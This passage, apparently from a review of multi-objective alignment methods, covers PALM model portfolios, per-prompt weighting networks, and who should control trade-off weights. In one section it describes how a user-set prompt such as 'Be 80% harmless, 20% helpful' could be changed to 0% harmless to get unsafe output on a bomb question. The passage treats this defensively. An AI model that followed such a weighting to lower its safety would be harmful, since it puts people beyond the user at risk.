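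Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for d criteria and two settings, μ and α, between 0 and 1. PALM returns a portfolio with ε ≤ 2μ and δ ≤ 3dαR + 2μF, where R bounds the total size of the average rewards and F bounds the penalty. The portfolio contains at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d − 1)

models. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this limit is about 560 models for two criteria and 230,000 for three. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best policy for each set of weights, and any shortfall adds to the error.

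Actual portfolios were far smaller. The largest one reported for each task had three to six models. For four criteria from HelpSteer, the grid had 14,911 points, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 models and kept five. In two of the four tasks, the "models" were settings for mixing the predictions of existing models, and changing those settings takes much less computation than training a model.

If a portfolio's models use evenly spaced weights, some of them can give nearly the same responses. For the question "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?", a model with equal weights gave almost the same response as a model with all its weight on safety. PALM instead used weights of about 0.7 and 0.3, which produced a clearly different response.

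### Weights chosen for each prompt

Users may not know which weights they want, and the best weights may vary from one request to the next. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network to choose the weights from the prompt. For each prompt in a preference dataset, they take the response that people preferred, score it on every criterion and convert the scores into target weights:

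wₖ = exp(rₖ/τ) / (sum over all criteria j of exp(rⱼ/τ)), with τ = 0.1.

The formula assumes that a preferred response shows the right balance for its prompt, but a high score on a criterion doesn't mean that the criterion influenced the choice. B beats D by one point on each of the three criteria, so a label preferring B doesn't show their relative importance. Yet if we divide B's scores by ten, to get 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.9 for factuality and 0.3 for safety, the formula gives them weights of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.002. The weights also change if someone adds a constant to one reward model's scores, although such a constant has no meaning under the Bradley-Terry model.

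The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on the loss from fixed weights and another on the loss from weights chosen per prompt. The per-prompt bound shrinks towards zero with more data, but a lower bound near zero does not guarantee that the loss itself is small. The theorem therefore does not prove that per-prompt weights are better than fixed ones.

The experimental evidence is stronger. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on UltraFeedback with reinforcement learning, using either equal weights or per-prompt weights from their network. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests with GPT-4o as the judge, the win rate against GPT-4 was 44.2% with equal weights and 63.5% with per-prompt weights. On AlpacaEval 2, it rose from 41.4% to 47.3%. Training with one ordinary reward model reached 55.3% on Arena-Hard, so equal weights were a weak baseline there. These benchmarks measure overall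 quality, so the results don't show whether the network gives safety enough weight when a request is dangerous.

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training the weight network together with the language model. The network learns partly from the same formula and partly by choosing weights that help the language model predict its own high-scoring responses. This may make training smoother, but how easily a model can follow a set of weights has little to do with whether they suit the user.

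### Who sets the weights?

Rame and colleagues object to engineers fixing the trade-offs before training. They argue that this makes engineers responsible for a choice that should reflect users' values, and hides how the engineers made it. Choosing after training lets people compare actual models and lets different users choose differently. Tsoi and Dönmez would let the people affected decide which trade-offs a system should offer.

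Kim and colleagues also consider developers who want one model for a whole application but cannot choose suitable weights until they see how the models behave. They suggest that a portfolio could supply presets for users who cannot choose weights either. Liu, Xu and colleagues would not ask users to choose, and give the example of someone who wants advice on a sensitive political topic. In their method, the labellers whose preferences supplied the training data and whoever built the reward models make the decision instead.

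The case for user control is strongest for qualities such as length and humour, because the user bears most of the consequences. It is weaker for factuality, since hardly anyone wants a false claim about cold medicine, and users often cannot tell how much accuracy they would be giving up. Safety can also affect people who have no say in the conversation. A user who chooses a less cautious answer and then drives while drowsy endangers other people on the road.

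Some users will also want unsafe answers. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that anyone can use a weight meant to balance helpfulness and harmlessness to get less safe output. Lee and colleagues illustrate MAESTRO's prompt format by putting "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before a question about how to make a bomb. A user who controls that sentence could ask for 0% harmless. Hiding the sentence may not prevent this, because a user could type a similar one into the request.

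These are reasons for a developer or regulator to control safety, even if users control the other criteria. Tsoi and Dönmez leave open which trade-offs to offer, which they call a governance question. The objection about hidden choices still applies, but a developer can answer it by publishing the safety requirement, even if users can't change it.

A minimum level of safety, tested on each finished model, is a better requirement than a minimum weight on safety. In the earlier example with a dangerous response, a useless one and a compromise, a safety weight of 0.5 still produced the dangerous response half the time. With a portfolio of five models, a company can test all five and withhold any that fail. If users can enter any weights, the company has to test many settings and hope that the model behaves similarly between them.
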